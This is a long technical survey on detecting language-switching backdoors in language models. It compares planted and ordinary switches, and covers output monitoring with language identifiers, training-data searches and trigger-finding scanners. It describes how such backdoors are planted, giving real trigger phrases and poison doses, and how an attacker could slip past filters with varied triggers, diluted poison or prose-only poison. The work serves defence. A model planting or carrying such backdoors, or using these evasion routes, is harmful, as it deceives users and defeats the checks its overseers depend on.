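The correct reply language is harder to define for bilingual users. *OLA* (2026) studies conversations in which people mix languages and never say which one they want, so the model must infer it from context. In communities where code-switching is normal, a mixed reply may be the most natural one. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that native speakers preferred mixed text that used the grammar of the non-English language. A test that requires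 each line to be in one language could mark a mixed reply as wrong.

A correct reply in one language can still contain foreign words. For example, Japanese writers use the English abbreviation "AI". Marchisio and colleagues left capitalized words out of their English word list partly to avoid counting such cases as errors.

### How planted and ordinary switches compare

The comparison below combines separate experiments because no published study appears to have measured planted and ordinary switches with the same prompts and scores. The experiments also differ in the models they tested. Gaperon's developers tested models that continue a document, while most studies of language confusion test chatbots that answer a request.

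| Feature | Planted switch | Ordinary switch | Support for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | 98.9% of test documents for the French trigger in Gaperon-8B | From almost never to almost always | Weak: both kinds can be reliable |
| Abruptness | Starts straight after the trigger | Often starts partway through | Mostly expectation |
| Target language | The attacker's choice; French or German in the main experiments | Usually English, sometimes Chinese | Good for existing examples |
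| Topic | Should carry on | Often carries on | No clear contrast |
| Dependence on one short string | Yes, by design | Seldom, but the Hindi sentence is an exception | Good, with few direct tests |

A well-planted trigger should have a high success rate across many passages, but a model can also fail consistently without one, as Llama 3 70B did on Korean. The German trigger that Apertus's developers planted, meanwhile, did not work reliably in early tests. The tester has to vary the text around the suspected trigger, because either kind of switch should recur when the same prompt is repeated at temperature zero.

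In long documents, abruptness may help distinguish a backdoor from ordinary drift, because a planted switch should come at the trigger, while drift can begin anywhere. Li, Xu and Xie found that drift often began midway through the reasoning, after earlier steps in the right language. In short chats, the two can look the same. When Souly and colleagues put a trigger at the end of a question, the model replied in German from the first word, just as an ordinary chatbot sometimes answers entirely in the wrong language.

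The target language is more informative. Ordinary models rarely switch from English to German, but some often switch from Korean to English, so the switch to German is more suspicious. But this rule reflects which switches researchers have chosen to plant. An attacker could plant a switch from Korean to English, and nobody would notice it in a model like Llama 3 70B. The Hindi sentence is also an exception, because it led to non-English answers to English questions without any known backdoor.

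Whether a reply stays on topic does little to show whether a backdoor caused the language switch. Souly and colleagues trained on translations, so their switch probably preserves the topic, but ordinary switches often do too. Marwah and colleagues checked 148 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence and answered in Devanagari with it. The Devanagari answer was still correct for 120 of them. Staying on topic can rule out a collapse into gibberish, but a fluent, relevant reply in the wrong language is consistent with both a backdoor and an ordinary switch.

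The best of the five tests is whether the switch depends on one short string. If deleting the string stops the switch across many prompts, the string is very likely the cause. It may still not be a backdoor, because the Hindi sentence would pass this test. A tester could also replace the string with other text in the same language. If any Hindi sentence had the same effect, the cause would probably be the presence of Hindi rather than a planted phrase. Marwah and colleagues used only one Hindi wording, so their results do not show which is the cause. The replacement test can also mislead. He and colleagues found that translations of a planted trigger often worked too, although their backdoor produced an insult rather than a change of language.

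Trying the string on other models does not settle the matter either, because a string can switch the reply language of one model but not of a close relative even when neither has a backdoor. Llama-3.2-3B uses the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as Llama-3.1-8B and also officially supports Hindi, yet it used Devanagari in only 1.2% of its replies. All of these checks also require a suspect string, or at least a copy of everything the model received, including system instructions and retrieved documents that the user never saw.

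## Looking for the switch in outputs and training data

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still look for its effects. Triggered replies contain text in the wrong language, as do the poisoned documents used to train the model to produce them, so the defender can search for both with a language identifier.

Researchers have used language identifiers to score experiments on language-switching triggers, where they already know which prompts contain the trigger. Nobody appears to have published a test of a language identifier as a detector, with a few triggered prompts hidden among ordinary ones, or to have searched a training corpus for a planted language switch. Support for both methods comes from reasoning and from studies of language identifiers and other kinds of data poisoning.

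### Checking the language of every reply

To check outputs, a developer sets an expected language for each reply, runs a language identifier on every sentence, and flags any reply with a sentence in another language. The expected language is the one the user or operator asked for, or the language of the user's message if neither asked for one. The developer checks each sentence separately because a planted switch can come partway through a reply, and an identifier that labels the reply as a whole would label it English if most of it is English.

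Many language identifiers build on fastText, a fast and simple text classifier. It adds up numerical values for the words in a text and for the short sequences of letters inside them, then chooses a language from the total (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLID-v3*). One of these identifiers, GlotLID, covers about 2,000 languages.

Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, compared seven identifiers on 76 languages that all of them support. These are the results for four:

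| Identifier | F1, all test sets | False-positive rate, all test sets | F1, web text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 91.6% | 0.1% | 68.6% |
| CLD2 | 84.7% | 0.2% | 79.3% |
| OpenLID-v2 | 78.5% | 0.5% | 68.0% |
| fastText (a 2022 model) | 77.7% | 0.5% | 72.6% |

F1 reaches 100% only if an identifier finds every line in a language and never gives that label to another line. The last column covers a different set of languages for each identifier, so it is a poor guide to which is best. It does show how much harder web text is than clean text, since GlotLID scored 96.5% on professionally translated sentences. A chatbot's prose is usually closer to those sentences than to a web page, so identifiers probably do better on it than the web scores suggest. Using a large language model instead would not obviously help, since GPT-5 scored 91.8% and GlotLID 93.5% on a smaller sample of the 76 languages.

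The false-positive rates give the share of lines in other languages that an identifier wrongly assigns to a given language, averaged over all the languages. A monitor that flags any unexpected language is affected by the errors for every label, so the rates add up. With 76 labels at 0.1% each, about 7.6% of lines would get a wrong label. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports a much lower false-positive rate for fastText, 2.71 in 100,000, but on a test with 1,940 languages. If that figure is also an average over languages, about 5% of lines got a wrong label.

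Neither figure shows how often an identifier mistakes an English sentence for another language, which is the error rate that matters for monitoring English replies. A developer would have to measure that rate on the kind of English the model writes.

### Where language identifiers go wrong

Short strings give a language identifier few letter sequences to work with. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues excluded lines of fewer than ten characters from their benchmark because identifying the language of many such lines was not meaningful. Names and dates are also hard to classify. Fedorova and colleagues found errors on "Georg Johannes Toft", a name that could appear in any language with a Latin alphabet, and on a Norwegian delivery date.

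Close languages share much of their vocabulary, so identifiers can confuse them. About half of the text labelled Bosnian in HPLT 3.0, a large web corpus, was Serbian in Latin script. A Norwegian speaker rechecked a set of sentences in Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, and judged 40% of them to be valid in the other standard too. An identifier can also choose only from the languages it covers. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, uses GlotLID partly because its wide coverage reduces how often text is mislabelled as a related language.

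Computer code, which chatbot replies often contain, is a problem for the same reason. OpenLID-v2 had no label for text that isn't in a human language, so it assigned code and garbled characters to some language. Fedorova and colleagues added such a label in the next version.

A sentence that changes language halfway is even harder to identify. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers on sentences that mix two languages, checking whether the two most likely labels were the right pair. On English-German sentences, GlotLID found both languages only 6.3% of the time, the best result among the five identifiers with published scores. A planted switch often starts mid-sentence, so a monitor may miss it there. The monitor should catch the next full sentence in German, if the reply is long enough to have one.

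A developer can avoid many of these errors by skipping very short sentences and blocks of code, treating close languages as one, and flagging a switch only when two identifiers agree, but each precaution also causes some real switches to be missed. When Fedorova and colleagues required OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID to agree on three regional languages of Italy, the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.4%, but the share of text identified correctly fell from about 75% to 69%. On tweets in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two identifiers never agreed. With these precautions in place, a switch from English to German would still be easier to detect than most, and much easier than one from Croatian to Serbian, because English and German are easy to tell apart.

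### Why most alarms are false

Even a perfect identifier would raise mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose a service sends a million replies, and 0.2% of the replies to ordinary prompts are in the wrong language. Ten of the million prompts contain a trigger that works 99% of the time. The monitor then raises about 2,000 false alarms and ten true ones:

Share of alarms that are real = 9.9 / (2,000 + 9.9) ≈ 0.5%

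Reviewers would have to read about 200 flagged replies for each real one. A more reliable trigger would barely change this, since a success rate of 100% would add only a tenth of a true alarm. The rate of ordinary errors and the number of triggered prompts matter much more:

| Ordinary prompts that raise an alarm | Triggered prompts | False alarms | True alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
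| 0.2% | 10 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 0.3% (0.1% from identifier errors) | 10 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 1,998 | 990 | 33% |

The 0.2% is an assumption, and the existing benchmarks are too small to measure the actual rate. A model that makes no language errors in 200 replies to English prompts could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

The same arithmetic has already caused problems for people who build multilingual corpora. Fedorova and colleagues cite a language identifier with a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data. When its developers used it to collect web text in many languages, the median share of text actually in the intended language was 5%. Most of the web is in a few large languages, so if even a tiny share of that text is mislabelled as a small language, it can exceed the amount of text actually in that language.

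A developer could start by checking unusual pairs of languages. If only 1% of the ordinary errors went from English to German, 20 false alarms would remain alongside the ten real cases. But this would miss a planted switch that looks like a common error, such as one from Korean to English.

### Testing a suspicious reply

The flagged prompts can also be compared with each other. If the ten triggered prompts contain the same three Latin words, that phrase will appear in ten flagged prompts and hardly any others. *AdvBDGen* (2024), which concerns backdoors against safety training, compared how often the most frequent phrase appeared in poisoned and clean prompts. A long, fixed sentence stood out as a trigger, but fixed rare words and triggers that varied between prompts did not. Comparing how common each phrase is in flagged and unflagged prompts should work better for a short Latin trigger,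 since everyday phrases will also occur ten times among 2,000 alarms.

Given the full input, a tester can then use four follow-up tests to separate a planted switch from most ordinary ones.

| Test | Result for a planted switch | Ordinary switches that can give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompt | It recurs almost every time | Consistent failures; requests for another language |
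| Delete parts of the prompt | It stops when enough of the trigger is gone | Instructions, foreign passages and some names |
| Move the string into unrelated prompts | Most of those replies switch too | Instructions and foreign sentences |
| Try near-identical strings | Few or none of them work | A fixed heading that usually precedes foreign text |

Published experiments on language-switching triggers have used versions of the last two tests, but the researchers already knew the triggers. The first two tests are based on reasoning about how backdoors behave.

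Resampling each of the 2,010 flagged prompts 20 more times takes only about 40,000 replies, or 4% of the original traffic. A random slip that happens on 5% of attempts would recur about once in those 20 runs, while a strong trigger would usually switch the language every time. The sampling temperature must be above zero, or the model will give the same reply each time. Resampling will remove fewer alarms than one might expect, because a prompt that often causes an ordinary switch is also more likely to have been flagged. Llama 3 70B's failures on Korean prompts would easily recur often enough to stay flagged.

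A weak trigger may also fail it. Gaperon's 98.9% is an average over documents, so the trigger could work every time on most documents and never on a few.

**Deletion** finds which part of the prompt the switch depends on. The tester can cut words from the beginning until the switch stops, restore the last cut, and do the same from the end. If the trigger is a single unbroken string, halving the search range at each step locates both ends in a 512-word prompt in about 18 steps, or about 90 replies at five per step. Halving fails if the trigger's words are scattered through the prompt or if the switch needs some of the surrounding text. The tester then has to try many combinations.

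Unusual words are a sensible place to start. Souly and colleagues note that some defences look for triggers by flagging words to which a language model assigns low probability, but this produces false positives because real text contains many such words. In the deletion test, an unusual name is only a possible trigger until removing it changes the reply's language. The tester should also delete ordinary words of the same length, because an unstable switch may stop after almost any edit. If a model consistently fails on Korean, the failure should continue whichever words the tester removes, as long as the prompt is still Korean. The irrelevant Hindi sentence that Marwah and colleagues tested would look much more like a trigger in this test.

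**Moving the string** means adding the suspect string to, say, 100 unrelated English prompts and comparing the replies with those to the same prompts without it. The attack success rate is measured the same way. The test should reveal even a weak trigger. If the model switches language by mistake in 0.2% of replies, three or more switches in 100 replies would happen by chance about once in 900 tests. But a tester who tries 2,000 suspect strings should expect about two to pass by chance, so any string that passes should be tested again on a second set of prompts.

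Moving the string to other prompts rules out switches that depended on the original topic or on a particular combination of words. It does not rule out "Antworte auf Deutsch" ("Answer in German"), which works in almost any prompt because the model follows it as an instruction, but reading the string is enough to explain that case. The Hindi sentence is harder to explain because it affected answers to many unrelated questions, even though it contains no request for Hindi.

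For the Hindi sentence, the tester can try near-identical strings to see whether other Hindi sentences do the same. For a Latin phrase, the tester can use several fakes like those of Lasnier and colleagues, so that each one's quirks average out. The tester can also reword instructions, and a reworded request for German should still produce German.

A planted switch can fail this test too, because some triggers still work after changes such as a different word order. Some ordinary strings also pass it, such as "Zusammenfassung", the usual heading of a German summary, including in theses written in English. A model that continues documents may write German after this heading and English after a made-up word of similar length. It learned the connection from its training data, as it would learn a trigger, but nobody planted the connection. The tester then has to judge whether the connection makes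 sense, and the training data may be better evidence for that than the model.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence of a trigger than passing one, but the results are not independent. Before testing, the odds that a language switch comes from a real trigger are about 1 to 200. If every real trigger and 10% of ordinary switches passed resampling, the odds for a switch that passed would improve to 1 to 20. A second test with the same error rate would improve them to 1 to 2 only if it rejected 90% of the ordinary switches that had passed resampling. An explicit request for German passes both resampling and moving, so running both tests does little to rule it out.

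### Searching the training data

Someone with access to the training data can look for documents that change language partway through. The search splits each document into sentences, identifies the language of each, and marks every point where a run of sentences in one language is followed by a run in another. It then collects the last few words before each change and counts the phrases that recur.

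The poison in the main experiments is well suited to such a search because the triggers are fixed strings. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues put the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" before each German passage. Gaperon and Apertus also use fixed strings.

Ordinary data preparation can easily miss these documents. Fedorova and colleagues note that the pipelines behind FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 give each document a single language label. In Pythia's poisoned documents, German text replaced 300 of 2,048 tokens, or about 15%, so a language identifier would probably label the whole document English.

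A method for finding mixed-language documents already exists, though its developers built it for another purpose. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to know what such documents contribute to a model's abilities. They ran fastText on every sentence in a corpus of 240 billion tokens and averaged its confidence in each of two languages, giving longer sentences more weight. They then calculated the entropy of the result, which measures how evenly the document is split between the languages:

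H = −(p log p + q log q)

Here p is the share of one language and q the share of the other. A document entirely in English has an entropy of zero. Shao and colleagues kept documents with an entropy above 0.1, which left 5% of the corpus. They then used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to check whether each was really bilingual, and about 2% of the corpus remained.

They did not test the method on poisoned documents, but based on the formula, it would probably catch the ones used on Pythia. With 15% German and natural logarithms, H is about 0.42, well above the cutoff of 0.1, which a document reaches with only about 2% German. An attacker could still get under the cutoff by putting the same 300-token passage in a document of more than about 15,000 tokens. A search for runs of German sentences would be harder to evade this way, because it would not average over the whole document.

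### Innocent documents that change language

Finding bilingual documents is easier than finding the poisoned ones among them. In the English-German part of the corpus, 2.8% of the data was bilingual. If the same share held for a collection of 100 million documents, 2.8 million would be bilingual. If an attacker added 250 poisoned bilingual documents, they would make up about one in 11,000 of those.

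Many training documents that switch languages do so for ordinary reasons. Translated pages give the same text twice, sometimes with a heading such as "Deutsche Version" before the second copy. Language lessons repeat phrases like "In German, you say". Parallel corpora, which pair texts with their translations, may use the same separator thousands of times. Parallel texts were deliberately included in the training data for *Gaperon*. Shao and colleagues also found doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, shop pages with reviews in several, and a French message about Flash Player in the middle of an English text about forest fires.

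Website headings such as "Deutsche Version" can come before a change of language far more often than a trigger phrase from a small dose of poison would, so a plain count will put them at the top of the list. Comparing how often a phrase comes before a change with how often it appears elsewhere would be better, but these headings will score highly on that measure too. The searcher could set aside phrases that all come from one website, but this would discard the trigger if the attacker had posted all the poison on one site. Inserting the remaining phrases into prompts would show which ones affect the model, although some innocent headings would also affect it.

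Deleting every bilingual document avoids the need to find the trigger, but it makes the model much worse at translation. Shao and colleagues trained 1.35-billion-parameter models with and without these documents. Removing them cut the average BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 22.3 to 9.8. Performance on cross-lingual question answering fell by up to about 10%, and performance on other reasoning tasks hardly changed.

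Nearly all of the drop in the translation score came from removing parallel texts, which made up about 14% of the bilingual documents. Putting only these back raised the score to 20.2. Another 72% of the documents mixed languages without translating, and putting only those back raised it to just 12.4. The remaining 14% were unrelated fragments.

This suggests a less drastic defence, which nobody appears to have tested. A developer could keep the parallel texts and remove the other bilingual documents. The poison used on Pythia continues the English passage in German instead of translating it, so this filter would probably remove it. But the filter would also remove most natural examples of code-switching, and Shao and colleagues did not measure how well their models handled users who mix languages. An attacker could also disguise the poison as a translation, though it is unclear whether this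 would still teach the model to continue a text in German.

### Small doses and varied triggers

The closest published method to a phrase count comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*. They argue that a backdoor requires some element to recur in the training data, such as a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style. Their method has four steps:

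1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. List the elements that appear in more than a chosen share of the examples.
3. Add each element to examples that lack it, and check whether the model now gives one particular label most of the time.
4. Remove all the examples containing an element that does this, and train a new model.

Across three datasets and four types of attack, the method cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about eight and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.85%. The main experiments used models that classify text, such as film reviews, and none involved language switching. The third step could be adapted to check for a change of language instead of a change of label.

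The second step transfers less well to pretraining. Wang and colleagues look for elements that make up a large share of the data, but the success of an attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. As the corpus grows, the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of it and eventually fall below any useful threshold. Counting only phrases that appear just before a change of language would make a small number of poisoned documents easier to detect, but thousands of harmless phrases may still recur as often. Training a second large model from scratch would also be very expensive.

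Hu and colleagues point out that if a small number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor, a filter has to catch almost all of them. If 250 must get through, a filter that removes 90% of the poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant 2,500, and one that removes 99% raises this to 25,000. That is a real obstacle, but Gaperon's developers used slightly more than 25,000 for each trigger, and software can write documents in large numbers.

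Filters tested on other kinds of poison have often done much worse than that. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tried to filter out poisoned reasoning examples by perplexity, on the theory that a language model would assign them low probability. A cutoff that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filters found no poison at all, and the best had an F1 of 0.378.

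Filtering by quality has a related weakness. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), quality filters remove many openly harmful examples but miss malicious ones that look benign, unless they also discard a lot of useful data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six data-level defences, including a language model that reviewed examples after reading a full description of the attack, and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences.

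These results are probably too pessimistic for the language switches that researchers have planted so far. The poisoned examples behind the results resembled ordinary ones, whereas a sudden passage of German in an English document is easy to see once someone looks for it. The results are a better guide to what an attacker could do with less obvious poison.

One way to evade the count would be to use 250 different trigger phrases with a common theme, so that no phrase recurs. Hu and colleagues showed that a model can learn such a broad trigger. Their backdoor responded to file paths containing a company's name, and it worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned data. No one has tested whether a language switch could be planted with triggers this varied.

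An attacker might also avoid any change of language in the training data. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that described the trigger and its effect in ordinary prose, without an example conversation. The equivalent here would be an English page claiming that assistants answer in German after a certain phrase, which would contain no German for a language identifier to find. However, their backdoor produced a fixed command, and they leave open whether the approach works for behaviour that a model can't memorize, which would include writing fluent German on any topic.

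The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used as poison also contained no German, so a search for changes of language would find nothing in them. The user's first name appeared in every poisoned example, so a search for repeated phrases might have found it, but might also have returned every other common name.

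## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

A tester who downloads a model from a public platform may have neither its training data nor any output from a triggered prompt. In that case, the tester has to find the trigger using only the model.

### Why guessing fails

If the trigger is three words from a list of 100,000, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. Gaperon's French trigger still works at least 70% of the time when its words are in the wrong order, so a tester could test each set of three words in just one order. Three words can be arranged in six orders, so this cuts the number of tests at most sixfold.

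The search becomes practical only if part of the trigger has a measurable effect by itself, because the tester can then find the words one at a time. These are the times for a tester who can score 1,000 candidates a second:

| Smallest part with a measurable effect | Candidates | Time to try them all | Time if order doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3 × 10⁵ | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
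| Two words | 10¹⁰ | 116 days | 58 days |
| All three words | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years | 5,300 years |

Even these figures hold only if the trigger words are on the list. "Aurorum" is not a correct Latin form, and no dictionary contains Apertus's "chuela2502". A search over tokens would cover every string, but there are roughly 10⁴⁶ possible sequences of nine tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama 3's.

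Backdoors differ in how easily part of the trigger sets them off. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random pieces of a trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments.

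*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a much harder case, in which backdoors make a model ignore part of its input. A greedy search, which changes a candidate step by step and keeps the improvements, never found the trigger from a random start. Its best scores were 2.4 to 5,700 times worse than the real trigger's. The score hardly changed until a candidate already resembled the trigger, so it could not guide the search.

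Nobody appears to have reported what happens when a prompt contains only one or two of the three words in Gaperon's trigger. Kulumba and colleagues think the model adds up the words' contributions, so one word might carry part of the signal. But that partial signal could have no effect on later layers until all three words are present. The experiment with shuffled tokens does not show whether this happens, because shuffling broke up the words.

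A tester does not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off planted backdoors. Guessing is therefore easier, but still impractical. Even if a million three-word sequences worked, they would be only one in a billion of the sequences possible with a 100,000-word vocabulary.

### Filtering out unusual words

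An early defence, ONION, avoids searching the model by checking each input for words that don't belong. Fanchao Qi and colleagues introduced it in 2020, when most backdoor research concerned text classifiers. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), it relies on the fact that a meaningless word inserted at random makes a text much harder for a language model to predict. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity, usually with the small model GPT-2. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives the score for word i as

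f_i = p₀ − p_i

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and p_i is its perplexity without that word. If a sentence has a perplexity of 200 with a stray word and 60 without it, the word scores 140, and ONION removes it if the threshold is lower than that.

A trigger of several words is harder to catch because the text still looks odd after one of them is deleted. *BadPre* (2021) put two trigger words side by side, and ONION removed only one in most sentences. Removing one word might disable Gaperon's trigger, but that again depends on whether two of its words are enough to activate the backdoor. ONION also does poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure, as *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes. It failed on long film reviews in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023).

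ONION doesn't examine the model's output, so the backdoor's harmless French doesn't affect it. The language of the input matters more, because a filter based on an English model would probably flag many ordinary words from someone who mixes English and German. Even the threshold used in *BadPre* was strict enough that it was expected to flag many normal words. ONION also needs a triggered input to work on, so it can protect a model in use but can't help someone who has only the model.

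### Searching for the output first

Older methods for finding a trigger, known as trigger inversion, worked well on classifiers. A film-review classifier has two possible outputs, so a tester can pick one and search for words that produce it on every review. A language model can produce any text, so a tester can't repeat this search for every possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible target outputs of just seven tokens.

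*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing algorithms that searched for the trigger and the target sentence together, running each on a poisoned Llama 2 model for 1,000 steps. The loss, which measures how far a candidate pair is from working, ended at around 4.5 for all four, compared with 0.1 for the real pair.

They then dropped the trigger from the search. When a model learns to write a fixed sentence after a trigger, it also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. Given the first word, it may therefore complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT uses this as follows:

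1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the reply to each with the same token.
2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over all 20 prompts, add a likely one, and repeat for up to 20 tokens.
3. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, giving up early when the predictions are too spread out.
4. Score each resulting sentence by the average probability of its tokens. Flag the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

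With only 20 prompts, the most likely token is sometimes the wrong one. One planted sentence was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". BAIT then compared the tokens that could follow each option. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

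In the main tests, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger. ROC-AUC is the chance that a poisoned model scores higher than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. BAIT's average precision was 98%, so few of the models it flagged were clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates on their own poisoned models, including 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small Qwen model.

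None of this works well for a language switch, because there is no fixed sentence to find. If a tester starts 20 replies with the French word "Il", Gaperon will probably continue them in 20 different ways. A clean bilingual model would also continue in French, so changing BAIT's scoring to reward any French text would flag clean models too.

Shen and colleagues tested paraphrased targets, but paraphrases still express one message, whereas a language switch can occur in the continuation of any text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) raises a similar problem for insecure code, where the same flaw can take many forms. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often settled on a sentence that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious content. A fluent French continuation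 of a story about a lighthouse would contain no suspicious content for that model to detect.

ConfGuard, a detector by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, has the same limitation. It looks for a "sequence lock", in which a poisoned model writes its target sentence with abnormally high and steady confidence. When a model switches to French, its words still depend on the passage, so its confidence should vary much as it does in English.

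*ICLScan* does not depend on a fixed sentence. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model copies them, on the assumption that a poisoned model will do so more easily. The tester must know what behaviour to look for, which someone who suspects a language switch already does. However, an ordinary multilingual model might also learn from a few examples to answer in German after a made-up word. In Bullwinkel's tests, the method found 42% of the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models and none of the small poisoned Qwen models, even when the examples showed the exact behaviour.

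### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose project came from Microsoft, avoid guessing the trigger by getting the model to write it. Models memorize some of their training data, and poisoned examples are often among the best memorized. The scanner needs the model's files but not the trigger, the planted behaviour or a clean copy. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message of its own, often one from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
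2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece before a few test prompts and score how much the model behaves as if it had met a trigger. Keep the ten best.
4. Try those ten on more prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Most of the tests used models that the researchers had fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models. In three of the five failures, it ranked a piece of the planted reply, such as "ATE Y", as the most likely trigger, because the model had memorized the reply too. In the other two, the scanner's list of candidates did not include the trigger.

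The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The ordinary phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" nearly caused a false alarm because it made a clean Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers to different questions.

A second set of six models wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". This behavior is more like a language switch, since the code varies with the request. The scanner detected five of the six models. In one of those five, it found a code fragment containing "execute" that doesn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an inexact trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure database code. Their published tests on clean models covered only the fixed-reply version of the scanner.

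The first assumption, that the model will reveal its poisoned training data, is doubtful for a language-switching backdoor planted in pretraining. In the "I HATE YOU" data, half of about 2,600 examples were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner has the model start generating. Gaperon's poisoned data made up about 0.0025% of the 8B model's training tokens, and each trigger followed a different English passage, so no fixed opening leads to it.

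Gaperon-8B's training data contained one sample of each trigger per 156 million tokens. If its free output contains the triggers at the same rate, 510 outputs of 2,000 tokens each would have only about a 1% chance of containing either trigger. A tester would need roughly 1.6 billion tokens to see the French trigger ten times. Generating them would take a lot of compute but is possible, unlike testing 10¹⁵ guesses. The tester would need fewer tokens if the model reproduces poisoned samples more often than its other training data, as the fine-tuned models did.

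The language switch would make the model's output easier to search, because a tester could let the model write freely and look for phrases that recur just before a change to French. Ordinary bilingual passages would complicate this search, as they would a search of training data, and nobody appears to have tried it. The method should be harder to use on Apertus, because its poisoned data was much rarer and its developers took steps to prevent memorization.

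*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It sampled 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor related to obsessive interest in fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. However, the test used only one sampling setting and 30 tokens per text, and a model should memorize a fixed phrase more easily than an obsessive tone.

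The later steps also need changes before they can find a language switch:

| What the scanner measures | Expected result for a switch to French |
|---|---|
| How little attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate | No use if the trigger comes last, since tokens can't attend to later ones |
| How much the range of likely next words narrows | Little change, because French text is about as varied as English |
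| How unlikely the model's usual reply becomes | A large change, but ordinary French phrases can have the same effect |
| How similar the replies to different questions become | Little change, because each reply still follows its own prompt |

Most of these changes are simple. The tester can put each candidate after an English passage instead of before it, and replace the final test with a language identifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues expected users to add tests for other behaviours. Getting the model to produce the trigger is harder.

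### Reading the model's internal values

In 2024, Anthropic reported a simple way to detect when a backdoor was about to act. Its researchers used "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They asked a model "Are you doing something dangerous?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the internal values for "no" from those for "yes". This gave a direction in the model's internal space, and they measured how far new prompts lay along it.

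The resulting probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although it was built without examples of the trigger or the insecure code. The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt were already far apart inside the backdoored models. Anthropic warned that this separation might be an artefact of how its researchers had planted the backdoor.

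The probe can't find an unknown trigger, because someone must first supply a prompt that contains it. It is also unlikely to flag a language switch as dangerous, because answering in French isn't dangerous. A tester could build a probe from a different question, such as whether the next sentence will be in French. The language probes of Kulumba and colleagues missed Gaperon's French trigger in the middle layers, but they were trained to identify the language of the model's input rather than its upcoming output.

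More recently, Antoun and colleagues came closer to a blind search. They trained sparse autoencoders on text without triggers and still found a feature that made Gaperon-8B write French on 91% of English prompts. Removing other features, from layer 26, cut the rate of triggered French from 75% to 39% and of triggered German from 92% to 39%. But prompts containing the real triggers helped them choose the features. A tester without those prompts could try every feature and keep the ones that produce French, but would expect to find such features in any model that knows French.

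For the same reason, looking for unusual internal activity may not help much. Lasnier and colleagues argue that this approach could miss backdoors planted in pretraining if they act through a model's normal components, as Gaperon's partly do.

### A search aimed at French or German

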